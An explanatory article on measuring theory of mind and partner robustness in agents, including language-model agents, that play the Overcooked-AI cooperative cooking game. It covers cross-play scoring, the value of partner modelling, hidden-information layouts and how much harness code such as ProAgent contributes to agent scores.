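# Theory-of-mind and partner-robustness tests for language-model agents in cooperative cooking games

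## The cooking game and the question it is used to answer

Overcooked-AI is a simulated kitchen in which two cooks make soup and share a score. It is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game that Ghost Town Games released in 2016, and researchers use it to study how well artificial agents cooperate with each other and with people. Most early agents were small neural networks that learned the game by trial and error. More recently, researchers have used language models, which are trained on text, to control a cook. The model receives a written description of the kitchen and replies with what to do next.

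A high score in the cooking game doesn't necessarily show that an agent models its partner. Working well beside another cook seems to require some grasp of what that cook is doing, such as whether she is about to fetch a plate or expects you to do it, but making soup is a routine that can go well without that understanding. An agent that fills the nearest pot, fetches a plate when the pot is full and backs off when someone is in the way may do fine with a great many partners.

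### The rules and the five kitchens

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the kitchen as a grid seen from above, with onions, dishes and soups as the only objects. At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with the tile it is facing. By interacting, a cook picks up an onion or a dish from a dispenser that never runs out, drops an onion into a pot, or puts down whatever it holds on an empty counter.

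A soup needs three onions in one pot and 20 time steps of cooking. In the version used in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), cooking starts automatically once the third onion is in. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area. Both players receive 20 points for each delivery, whoever did the work, and nothing else earns points. An episode usually lasts 400 steps, so one pot could finish at most 20 soups, worth 400 points, and the time spent filling and emptying the pot lowers that considerably. Later releases relaxed the recipe, and the current software package allows up to three ingredients per soup, according to PyPI's *Overcooked-AI* page. Both cooks see the whole kitchen at all times, and none of the six actions sends a message.

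Five maps, or layouts, have become standard. In two of them, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the cooks' main difficulty is staying out of each other's way. Cramped Room is a small shared floor with a single pot, which the cooks must keep in use even though they easily collide. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop, where two cooks moving in opposite directions meet head on.

Asymmetric Advantages puts the cooks in separate areas. Each can make a whole soup alone, according to *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), but one side is nearer to the onions and the other is nearer to the serving area, so a pair does better by dividing the labour. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone because the things a soup requires are on different sides of the map. The cooks cannot collide, but they have to plan together and pass items across.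 Counter Circuit is a larger ring around a long central table. Carrying each onion around the ring works but is slow. The better plan, which is not obvious, is to pass onions over the table to a partner near the pots. The cooks also often get in each other's way in the narrow passages, according to *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026).

### The 2019 result

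Carroll and colleagues built the kitchen to make a point about self-play, in which an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. The most celebrated game-playing agents of the time had learned this way, and in games such as Go they beat human experts. Carroll and colleagues argued that beating humans after self-play is easy in competitive games, because an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In their toy example, an agent that plans for the worst expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake can hurt the agent. An agent that counts on its partner to choose the best branch expects 8 points but gets 1 when the partner errs.

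To see whether this happens in the cooking game, they recruited pairs of people online and kept between 12 and 17 games per layout. They divided the games into two sets and trained an imitator on each by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the model learns to predict the move a person made from the state of the kitchen. One imitator served as a practice partner for agents in training. They held back the other as a human proxy, which stood in for a person at test time.

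Three kinds of agent then learned the game by reinforcement learning: one in self-play, one in a population of three agents that trained with each other, and one with the practice imitator. Each played 400-step episodes with the held-back proxy, 100 for each of five training runs. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but struggled to match even the plain imitator when paired with the proxy. The agents that had practised with an imitator did much better with the proxy. The proxy's clumsiness can't account for the whole shortfall, because an agent trained directly with that proxy scored well above the self-play agents when playing with it. However, the proxies played a good deal worse than the average person in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so results from those two layouts are a poorer guide to performance with human partners.

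The human trial had 60 participants, each of whom played all five layouts with only one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with an imitator beat both rivals in three layouts and roughly tied with the better rival in the other two. Scores differed significantly by kind of agent (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the advantage over self-play was also significant (p = .01). But Carroll and colleagues had first removed 41 games, some because the recordings were broken and others because the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06), so the trial supports the simulation results but is weaker evidence.

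Their observations of individual games suggest one reason for the weaker effect. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route to the serving area even when a person was standing on it, and people learned to keep out of the way. That raises the joint score without any improvement in the agent, so the score is an unreliable measure of the agent's skill. People could do less to help in Asymmetric Advantages, where the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot and would wait there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, later described the general weakness as overfitting to training partners, and said that population training has the same weakness.

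Carroll and colleagues considered whether the better agents had improved simply because their practice partner, an imitator, plays erratically and so exposes them to more states of the kitchen. If so, it may not matter whether the imitator resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training should also have made agents more robust and hadn't solved the problem. Newer evidence from pairing agents with each other is more favourable to this explanation.

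### Scoring an agent with strangers

Self-play is also the name of a test: pair an agent with a copy of itself and record the score. In cross-play the two agents were trained or built independently. Cook 1 and cook 2 start in different places and in some layouts have different jobs, so a fair cross-play score averages over both seatings. Writing J for the average joint score, the cross-play score of agents i and j is

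J(i, j) = ½ [ J(i as cook 1, j as cook 2) + J(j as cook 1, i as cook 2) ]

which is the formula that Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give for two-player games. Suppose agents A and B have each learned Coordination Ring in self-play, A always walking clockwise and B always anticlockwise. The scores might look like this:

| | A as cook 2 | B as cook 2 |
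|---|---|---|
| **A as cook 1** | 200 | 110 |
| **B as cook 1** | 50 | 200 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which are 200 each, or ten soups. The mixed pairs are off the diagonal, and their average, the cross-play score, is ½ (110 + 50) = 80, or four soups. Both agents would look excellent if tested only with their own copies, because those tests would not reveal the 120-point gap between self-play and cross-play.

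Gaps of this size do occur. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents per layout in self-play, each from a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a training run), and then paired them all with one another. These are the mean scores:

| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 |
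| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 |

Most of the Counter Circuit pairings did poorly or failed. Gessler and colleagues then repeated the training with episodes that started from a much wider range of kitchen states. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, but the gap in Forced Coordination fell from 61 points to 8. They conclude that most of the gap in these kitchens comes from agents meeting states they have never seen, and much less of it from clashing habits. Their result also makes unfamiliar states seem a much more likely explanation for the 2019 findings than Carroll and colleagues thought.

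A small gap alone doesn't show that agents play well. Two agents that score only 20 with every partner, including themselves, have no gap. Wolski and colleagues therefore discard agents whose self-play score is too low before computing any cross-play scores.

How independent the partners are also matters. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) distinguishes cross-play among runs of one training method from cross-play among different methods, and notes that the first, though easier to run, doesn't show whether an agent can cope with partners trained by another method. Wolski and colleagues tested an intermediate case by writing 22 versions of one method for a cooperative game called Yokai. Among the 11 versions that played competently, the average score was nearly the same for pairs within a version (4.89) as for pairs across versions (4.85). Different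 seeds may therefore be a decent substitute for different programmers implementing the same method, at least for that game and that method. The result doesn't show that they can substitute for partners trained by a different method, let alone for human partners.

The aim of this pairing is zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an independently developed partner without joint training or prior agreement. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent in self-play settles with its copy on one of the nine and scores a full point every time, but an agent from another training run settles on a different lever. Because nothing distinguishes the nine, two strangers who choose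 among them can expect 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11. The sensible choice for strangers is the 0.9-point lever, which an agent that maximizes its self-play score would never pull.

Hu and colleagues study a version of the problem in which an agent has a fixed policy and no time to learn about its partner. They contrast it with ad hoc teamwork, a related line of research where agents learn about their teammates during play. Cooking studies can test for either ability. *Partner robustness* is keeping a high joint score across partners the agent was not trained or tuned with. *Adaptation* is changing one's behaviour in response to evidence about the present partner. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever is robust with strangers who reason the same way, but it does not adapt to them.

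### Theory of mind and scripted competence

Theory of mind is the ability to represent another agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and to use them to explain or predict what it does. Psychologists have mostly tested for it in children with the false-belief task. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave, and then sees Anne move the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. A child who gives this answer has predicted Sally's action from a belief the child knows is false.

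Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues report in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021) that three-year-olds consistently fail these tasks and most children pass by about four and a half to five. They doubt the conclusion many psychologists drew from the failures, that the younger children don't understand false beliefs. In their experiment with 230 children, three-year-olds did as well as five- and six-year-olds on trials where the child didn't know where the object had gone. On their account, younger children may understand false beliefs but have trouble setting aside what they themselves know.

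The cooking game raises the opposite worry, that an agent may do the right thing without having a theory of mind. *Scripted competence* is success that comes from fixed rules for the task, whatever this particular partner believes or intends. It can be enough to pass many tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of short test scenes for the cooking game. In one, both cooks hold the same kind of object and the partner is closer to using it; the agent passes if it puts its own down on a counter. In another, the agent passes by moving out of the partner's path. A hand-designed planner with no memory of earlier play passed 95 per cent of the scenes of this kind, and even passed 75 per cent of those meant to require memory, such as noticing that a partner has stopped playing. None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement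 learning scored above 65 per cent on the tests. Knott and colleagues call their planner a "Theory of Mind" agent, but these results show only that it acted sensibly around other cooks.

### Three explanations of one step

Suppose a pot holds two onions and has room for one more. The tested agent and its partner are each carrying an onion towards it, and the partner is one tile closer. The agent steps aside, the partner drops in the third onion, and the soup starts to cook.

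The agent may be following a rule to get out of the way whenever another cook is closer to the pot. This rule uses only the positions of the two cooks, so it works the same whether the other cook is a person, a copy of the agent or a broken program. Cruder rules could also make the agent step aside. The imitators that Carroll and colleagues built often walked into each other and got stuck, so the team made them take a random action after three steps in one place. A spectator could easily mistake one of those random moves for making way on purpose.

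Or the agent may have predicted the partner's next move. Suppose the agent initially thought the partner was equally likely to be heading for the pot or a nearby counter. The partner then takes a step that it would take 90% of the time if it were heading for the pot and 30% of the time if it were heading for the counter. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is heading for the pot rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. The agent concludes that the partner will probably take the last place in the pot, so it moves out of the way. This is a modest form of theory of mind, because the agent attributes an intention to the partner.

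The third possibility is that the agent has a belief about its partner's belief. For example, an agent that has already given way twice may think the partner believes it will do so again, and so expect the partner to keep coming without slowing down. Both cooks can see every pot and counter, so an attentive partner is unlikely to be wrong about the onions, but it can be wrong about what the agent will do next. An agent that reasons in this third way keeps track of what its partner expects it to do, even when that expectation is wrong.

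All three explanations predict the step aside. If each makes it practically certain, observing it does not change the odds between them, even over a thousand replays of the same scene.

The same problem arises in published work. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (Lim, Tio and Ong, 2020) describes a cook for a similar game that infers its partner's current job by Bayes' rule, much as above, and drops a job if the partner is better placed to do it. Both cooks earn the same for any job, so the better-placed cook is the closer one, and Lim and colleagues note that a simple heuristic would explain the decision: "if my partner is closer, they have it covered". With human partners, their cook scored about 122 points more per map than a planner without the inference, in a game where a soup served immediately earns 150. But that planner also had no rule for leaving jobs to the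 closer cook, so the gain could come from the inference, the rule, or both.

To separate the explanations, a test has to keep the positions fixed and change the partner, for instance to one that always stops before reaching the pot. The agent with the fixed rule will step aside for that partner every time, and the pot will stay one onion short.

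## When a kitchen rewards modelling the partner

If a partner always stops short of the pot, an agent that recognised this could add the last onion itself and save the soup, which would raise the score. With many other partners, modelling the partner may add almost nothing, because one sensible way of cooking works well with nearly everyone. A high score is therefore easier to interpret when we know how much a perfect partner model could have added to it.

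### The value of knowing the partner

Suppose that partners come in types. A type is anything about a partner that affects how best to cook beside it, such as the job it prefers or the direction in which it walks round a ring. Write J(π, θ) for the average joint score when the agent follows policy π and its partner is of type θ. The value of partner modelling is then

V = E_θ [ max_π J(π, θ) ] − max_π E_θ [ J(π, θ) ]

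The first term is the expected score of an agent that is given the partner's type before the game starts and uses the best policy for that type. The second is the expected score of the best single policy used with every partner. That policy can react to the state of the kitchen, but it doesn't learn anything about the partner. V is never negative, because an agent that is given the type can always use the single policy.

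Suppose half of all partners fetch onions for the whole game and the other half serve. The pair scores 200 if the agent takes the job its partner isn't doing, and 100 if it duplicates its partner's work.

| Agent | With an onion partner | With a serving partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Always fetches onions | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Knows the type | 200 | 200 | 200 |

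Modelling the partner is worth 50 points here, because an agent that does it averages 200 and the best single policy averages 150. A generalist policy, which does whichever job the pot needs next, scores 180 with either partner. If it is included, it becomes the best single policy, and the value of modelling falls to 20 points, or one soup, even though the kitchen and the partners are the same. A researcher who never tried the generalist would overrate partner modelling by 30 points.

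The value of knowing a partner's type also depends on the pool of partners. If nine in ten partners fetch onions, an agent that always serves averages 190 points, so knowing the type can add only 10 more.

V is also an upper bound, because a real agent has to identify its partner's type while it cooks. An agent that plays like the generalist for the first 100 of 400 steps, then takes the job its partner leaves open, scores 45 + 150 = 195, which is 15 points more than the generalist. If it needs 300 steps to identify the type, it scores 185. That gain of 5 points, or a quarter of a soup, would be hard to detect in a small experiment.

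### Failures that need no partner model to fix

An agent that scores badly with unfamiliar partners may have a much simpler problem than a failure to model them. Gessler and colleagues show this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of N buttons, and Bob has to guess the animal from the light bulb that comes on. Button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog, so an even-numbered bulb always means a cat, whichever button Alice presses. Bob earns 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

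Pairs that had trained together did well, but their Bobs failed with other Alices because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob who had trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got perfect scores with every Alice. Partner modelling has no value in this game because the same policy is best with all of them. The Bobs who failed had just not seen enough bulbs.

Gessler and colleagues trace most of the gap between self-play and cross-play in the cooking game to the same cause. They narrowed the gap by training agents from more varied starting states, a method they call state augmentation. At the start of each training round, each of ten agents plays with every other, and the program saves every tenth state of the kitchen. Each agent then trains with a copy of itself as usual, except that every episode begins from a randomly chosen saved state. After ten rounds,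 the agents have had as much training as ordinary self-play agents and no chance to agree on habits with one another.

| Layout | Self-play after augmentation | Cross-play after augmentation | Gap | Gap after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 255 | 4 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 277 | 276 | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | 269 | 198 | 71 | 118 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 193 | 8 | 61 |
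| Counter Circuit | 184 | 140 | 44 | 104 |

No pairing failed completely any more, and in Counter Circuit the average score with strangers rose from 59 to 140. Gessler and colleagues describe the gap as nearly closed across all layouts, which is generous for the two rings, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remain. Part of the 71-point gap is harmless, because some of the agents in Coordination Ring discovered faster routines that earn around 300 points with a copy of themselves, which raised the self-play average used for comparison.

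Another reason for caution is that the ten agents that supplied the saved states were also the partners in the test. A partner built differently could still lead an agent into situations that none of the ten produced.

Even so, it is hard to dispute their broader conclusion that the original kitchen is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. Nothing in it happens by chance, and both cooks see everything. When the starting positions are also fixed, a pair can in principle achieve the best possible score by following a memorised list of moves, without looking at each other. If something unexpected happens, each cook can work out a good new joint plan from what it sees. The two have problems only if they pick plans that clash straight away.

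These agents were small trained networks, and a language model may cope better or worse with an unfamiliar kitchen. But V depends on the kitchen and the pool of partners, so using a language model doesn't raise it. If a simple routine already gets nearly all the points available with a given pool, a language model can score very little more than that routine by using theory of mind.

### Partners who differ in skill

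One way to raise V is to use partners who are good at different jobs. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) did this in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, then checked whether the tested agent internally tracked the differences between partners.

Their partners could do two jobs, putting ingredients into the pot and serving the soup. Each partner had a cooldown for each job, the number of steps it had to wait between actions. The cooldowns in training were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps. The test used cooldowns of 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps, in combinations new to the agent. The tested agent had an extra action that set which job the partner was working on. It was a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next as a memory. It was rewarded for soups, with some early rewards for useful steps, and was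 not explicitly trained to represent its partner.

Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to read the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact, here the partner's speed at one job, from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They trained the probes on some games and tested them on others. At the first step, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected, since the agent had seen nothing of its partner yet. The accuracy of the hidden-state probes then rose as the game went on.

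Information about the partner rose most in agents that had trained with many partners and could assign the work. Agents that met the same variety of partners but couldn't assign the work held much less, even less than agents that had trained with only one partner. Training with varied partners evidently led an agent to remember whom it was working with only if it could act on that information.

The agents' behaviour fits this reading, since they tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster. In another experiment, a partner who was quick with ingredients was replaced halfway through a 600-step game by one who was quick at serving. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent mostly assigned the new partner to serving. This is adaptation in the strict sense. It is also better evidence than the probes that the agent used what it remembered, because a probe can find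 information that does not affect an agent's decisions.

The tested agent also had a cooldown, fixed at 2 steps. Mon-Williams and colleagues report in the appendix that when they made the agent faster than that, it settled on a policy that took no account of its partner. A fast enough agent can do every job itself, so it loses little by ignoring a slow partner. Test designers can therefore accidentally remove the need for a partner model by making the tested agent too capable for the kitchen.

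The study has two limits. Mon-Williams and colleagues kept the best of five training runs for each layout, so a typical run may show the effect less clearly. Speed is also an ability, so an agent that registers it learns something useful about its partner but nothing about what the partner believes or wants. These partners did whatever job the agent set, so they had few plans for it to work out.

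### What hidden information adds

In the ordinary kitchen, both cooks can see the state of every soup. If each cook sees only nearby tiles, a partner may know something the agent doesn't, walk out of sight, or believe that a pot still has room when the agent has just filled it. This last case is a false belief like the one in the Sally-Anne test, where Sally doesn't know that her marble has been moved.

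OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' new version of the game, deliberately hides information from the cooks. In their experiments, the cooks start in random places and see only two tiles in each direction. Only one cook can see the display that shows which of two soups to make. The right soup earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20. Without the penalty, a cook with everything in reach could ignore its partner and serve the two soups in turn, but the penalty reduces that routine's average score to zero.

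The new layouts come in pairs, one simple and one harder, and the pairs differ in how the recipe can get from one cook to the other. In Grounded Coordination, pressing a button reveals the recipe for a while but loses points. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but the cooks get a signal after a correct delivery, so they can try out a code and keep it if the right soup follows. Demo Cook has neither the button nor the signal, so the uninformed cook has to watch which ingredient its partner puts in the pot.

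Gessler and colleagues trained agents for these layouts in four ways. Besides self-play and state augmentation, they tried other-play, which randomly swaps the two ingredients in what each agent sees, so that a pair can't settle on an arbitrary code. They also tried fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a group of self-play agents saved at various stages of their training. With copies of themselves, the self-play agents earned between about 145 and 194 points. With strangers, the averages were as follows:

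| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Negative scores mean that the pair served more wrong soups than right ones or lost too many points pressing the button. Recordings of the games show that self-play agents invent codes, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter, and that a stranger who doesn't know the code stalls or keeps delivering the wrong soup. Practice in more states hardly helps with that. The simple Demo Cook kitchen is an understandable exception, since an onion in the pot already suggests onion soup and the agents didn't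 have to agree on its meaning first.

Of these kitchens, the Test-Time Protocol layouts most clearly reward partner modelling. Two partners may use opposite codes, so no fixed reading of the code is right with both, and the agent has to learn which partner it has. Grounded Coordination is a weaker case because one fixed strategy works with every partner. A cook that always presses the button, despite the penalty, can share the recipe with anybody, whatever codes they know. The four training methods mostly failed to produce such cooks, but that reflects the methods rather than the layout.

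Cooks can also lack information because they lose sight of each other. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, use a version of Counter Circuit, a ring kitchen with a corridor one tile wide, where each agent sees only the five-by-five-tile square around itself. This version has tomatoes as well as onions, and three recipes that mix them. They argue that in the onion-only kitchens, an agent only has to predict where its partner will go. Here it also has to infer which soup the partner is making, based on the contents of the pot and the dispenser the partner visits, and it will often be on the wrong side of the ring to see either.

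The window has to be small enough to hide part of the kitchen, but not so small that each cook in effect works alone. In a related game about making burritos, Yang and colleagues found that a three-by-three-tile window never showed the partner in one of the layouts.

The agent has a separate memory that estimates where its unseen partner is and what the partner will do next. During training, the simulator supplied the partner's true position and next action, but in the test the agent had only its own view. With 12 unfamiliar partners in the ring kitchen, it averaged 402 points, against 350 and 326 for two earlier methods, GAMMA and GOAT. Rewards and penalties for particular actions, such as picking up tomatoes, had given these partners unusual preferences.

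The partner estimates account for only part of that lead, because Yang and colleagues also gave their agent better practice partners. They tested the two changes separately in the burrito game. The baseline scored 163, adding the estimates alone raised this to 183, better practice partners alone raised it to 182, and the two together raised it to 249. The team also blanked out the estimates in a finished agent. Its score fell most with the partners that spent the most time out of view, where one would expect a partner model to help. But an agent that has learned to rely on a signal will usually do worse without it, so the comparison between separately trained agents is more convincing.

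Yang and colleagues ran two more controls. In the first, they retrained the whole system with a full view of the kitchen, and it scored 256, hardly more than the 249 it scored with a restricted view. The estimates may have made up for what the agent couldn't see, or there may have been little to make up for, since Yang and colleagues point out that this was the most open of the four burrito kitchens. In the second, they trained the baseline's own network to predict the partner's position and action as a side task. Its score dropped from 163 to 89, so learning to predict a partner can evidently interfere with learning to cook with one.

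These measurements cover the agent's estimates of positions and actions, not of the partner's beliefs. An agent could estimate positions and actions well in the ring kitchen without knowing that its partner is mistaken about the pot.

### When many plans score alike

Knowing a partner's abilities is different from predicting its actions. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, built an agent that infers a partner's abilities and carries the estimate over to new tasks. In their cooking game, a partner either has or lacks each of ten abilities, such as handling tomatoes, chopping or delivering. After watching a task, the agent draws 500 possible lists of abilities and works out the joint plan that would follow from each. It keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened and uses them as evidence about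 the partner.

The method's first test was a household game in which two agents tidy a flat. Each action has a cost, so some ways of dividing the work are clearly better than others. Over five tasks, the share of the agent's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75 per cent to below 30 per cent with a fairly able partner, and to below 5 per cent with a very limited one.

The agent's estimates of its partner's abilities also improved in the kitchen. After five tasks it was wrong about roughly a fifth of the abilities, and it assigned its partner far fewer impossible jobs. But the rate of corrections barely changed with two of the three kinds of partner, and fell only slightly with the third. Tisnikar and colleagues attribute this to the many joint plans that score about the same. The agent and its partner each had a different reasonable plan that respected the partner's limits.

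In the earlier example, imagine that every partner is perfectly able to do both jobs. An agent that has measured their abilities exactly still doesn't know whether this one is about to fetch onions or serve. What it needs to know is the partner's convention, the habit that settles which of several equally good plans it follows. Only a type that includes the convention gets the agent from 180 points to 200. (A correction need not cost any points, of course. Some of those in the household game arose because the two agents planned the same work in a different order.)

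The problem was worse with human players. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 participants, who played with some of their abilities switched off. The original method allows only one plan for each list of abilities, and people followed that plan so rarely that the method usually kept fewer than 10 of its 500 samples per task. It got between 46 and 75 per cent of the abilities wrong, depending on which were missing. A second version, which compares each list with up to 50 plans, got between 27 and 39 per cent wrong.

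That is a large improvement, but from a very poor start. In a third of the games, the participant couldn't handle any vegetables, which ruled out 3 of the 10 abilities. In those games, an agent that assumed the participant could do everything would have misjudged 30 per cent of the abilities, and the better method misjudged 29 per cent.

### Cooks that talk

Since conventions are hard to infer, the obvious remedy is to let the cooks talk. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the game into a benchmark for language models, with 30 open-ended tasks that encourage the agents to collaborate through messages in ordinary language. It also adds process measures, which assess how the agents collaborate as well as what they achieve. A final score is the same whether one cook asks for an onion and the other brings it, or one cook does all the work.

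Sun and colleagues tested 13 language models and found that they were good at working out what a task required, which a cook could do from the recipe alone. They had serious shortcomings in active collaboration and in continuing to adapt as the work went on, both of which involve the partner. The finding describes models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. It also doesn't identify what caused the shortcomings. A model may fail to ask for help because it doesn't track what its partner knows, or just because it seldom starts a conversation.

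Letting the partner talk changes what the test measures. Suppose the partner in the example announces that it will fetch onions. An agent with the rule "take the job the partner didn't mention" now scores 200 with both types. Knowing the partner's type would not raise that score, and the agent only has to read the announcement. Similarly, in the games that Tisnikar and colleagues recorded, the screen showed players the assistant's next action and let them overrule it, so they didn't need to work out what the assistant intended.

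Some need for a partner model remains. A cook that has seen the recipe must either realise that its partner hasn't or share the recipe regardless. Always announcing the recipe is another fixed rule, and it is enough in many kitchens. It works less well when there is a lot to say and each message takes time, because the cook then has to judge what its partner doesn't know.

Announcements can also be wrong. If a partner does what it announced with probability p, an agent that always believes it expects 200p + 100(1 − p) points. The generalist ignores announcements and scores 180, so believing the partner gives a higher expected score only if p is above 0.8. If the partner does what it announced only six times in ten, the trusting agent expects 160 points, and an agent that notices this can go back to being a generalist.

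This suggests how to test agents that talk. A researcher can pair the same agent with a partner that announces its plans truthfully, one that says nothing, and one that often announces one job and does another. If the agent does well only with the truthful partner, it has shown that it can follow messages. To do well with all three, it has to watch what the partner does, unless a generalist routine scores just as well in that kitchen. The researcher would need to check for such a routine first.

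## How a language model is made to play, and how much the surrounding code does

When a language model controls a cook, part of the cooking routine may already be in the code around the model. This code, called the harness, describes the kitchen to the model, limits what it can choose and turns each choice into moves. Whoever writes the harness has to know how to make soup in the game, so the agent's score partly reflects that person's knowledge.

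### One decision from start to finish

*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early harness for the cooking game that other researchers still reuse. We can follow one decision through the harness in the earlier kitchen, where the pot holds two onions and each cook is carrying another.

The simulator stores the kitchen as numbers, so the harness first converts them to text. In a simplified example from the paper, the text lists the coordinates of the dispensers, the pot and the serving area, then what each cook is holding and what is in the pot. The programmer has already picked out the facts that matter for making soup. But the sentences about the cooks don't give their positions, so a model that had only those sentences couldn't tell which cook was closer to the pot or which way its partner was walking.

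The prompt also contains standing instructions, which Zhang and colleagues divide into the task, the rules and, optionally, demonstrations. Their template numbers the demonstration scenes from 0 to 39, and each scene is followed by an analysis and then the desired action. The analyses include guesses about what the players will do next, so the model sees worked examples of reasoning about a partner before it starts playing.

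*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) includes a version of this prompt for a burrito kitchen. In it, the programmer tells the model that a cook must chop meat before grilling it, that rice goes in the pot, and that collecting either one takes a clean plate. The programmer also tells the model to guess the teammate's intent "from their position, held object, and nearby stations", so the model does not have to come up with the idea of modelling its partner or work out which clues to use.

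Next, the model chooses a macro-action, a multi-step instruction such as "fetch an onion". A soup takes about nine of them: fetch an onion and put it in the pot, three times, then fetch a dish, fill it and serve. The available macro-actions already break the recipe into useful steps, so the model doesn't have to discover that soup needs a dish. It still has to order the steps and decide which to leave to its partner.

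The model replies with an analysis of the scene, a guess at the teammate's intention, and a macro-action. In our kitchen it might write that both cooks have onions, that the teammate will probably fill the pot, and that it should put its own onion on the counter.

The harness then checks the plan against each macro-action's preconditions. To fill a dish with soup, for example, a cook must be holding a dish, and a pot must contain finished soup. If a precondition isn't met, a module called the Verificator has the model go through the preconditions one by one, find the one that failed and plan again.

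Once a plan passes, a module called the Controller carries it out. It finds routes using best-first search, a standard method that comes with the game. If the teammate blocks the way, the Controller looks for a detour. If the model has no clear goal, the Controller moves the cook at random, which Zhang and colleagues say breaks deadlocks.

This adds a fourth explanation for why the cook steps aside at the pot. The route-finder may have steered around the partner, or the cook may have moved at random, even if the language model did no reasoning about the partner.

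Afterwards, the harness compares the model's guess with what the teammate did. If the guess was wrong, the harness either replaces it with the actual behaviour or marks it as wrong. The model can use this record to adapt its next decision, although ordinary code detects the mistake.

### What ProAgent's parts contribute

Zhang and colleagues paired ProAgent with five kinds of trained agent, with ProAgent playing each of the two cooks. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 126 points as one cook and 129 as the other, compared with 96 and 101 for the best of the other agents. In Cramped Room, it was level with the best of them. In Forced Coordination, it was narrowly ahead as one cook but well behind as the other, with 31 points against 62.

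These were good results for an agent with no training in the game. However, the language model had a route-finder, while the five rivals were small networks that chose every move themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from the language model.

The ablations, which remove one component at a time, are more informative. In Cramped Room, the full agent scored 204 points. It scored 184 without the guess at its teammate's intention, and 100 without either the guess or the analysis of the scene. Most of the benefit came from having the model analyse the scene before choosing an action. The guess added 20 points, or one soup.

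The soup may not have come from understanding the partner. Cramped Room is the layout where self-play agents did almost as well with strangers as with their own copies, so there is little reason to expect a partner model to help much there. Writing down a guess about the partner also gives the model more text in which to plan. A fairer comparison would be with a model that writes an equally long note about something else, such as which pot will be ready first.

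The Verificator made a much larger difference. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the agent's success rate over 100 steps fell to 20 per cent. The 2023 model often proposed actions that the game doesn't allow, and it needed code to recognise them.

*CausalPlan* (2025) later put other models, open ones of up to 70 billion parameters, into the same harness and added a step that refines the actions they plan. A second model, Command R, writes the analysis of the scene. A score for "Llama-70B" therefore reflects the performance of both language models, ProAgent's code and the refinement step combined. *CausalPlan* also compares the agents with and without the refinement, which isolates the effect of that step but doesn't show how well the harness would do without a language model.

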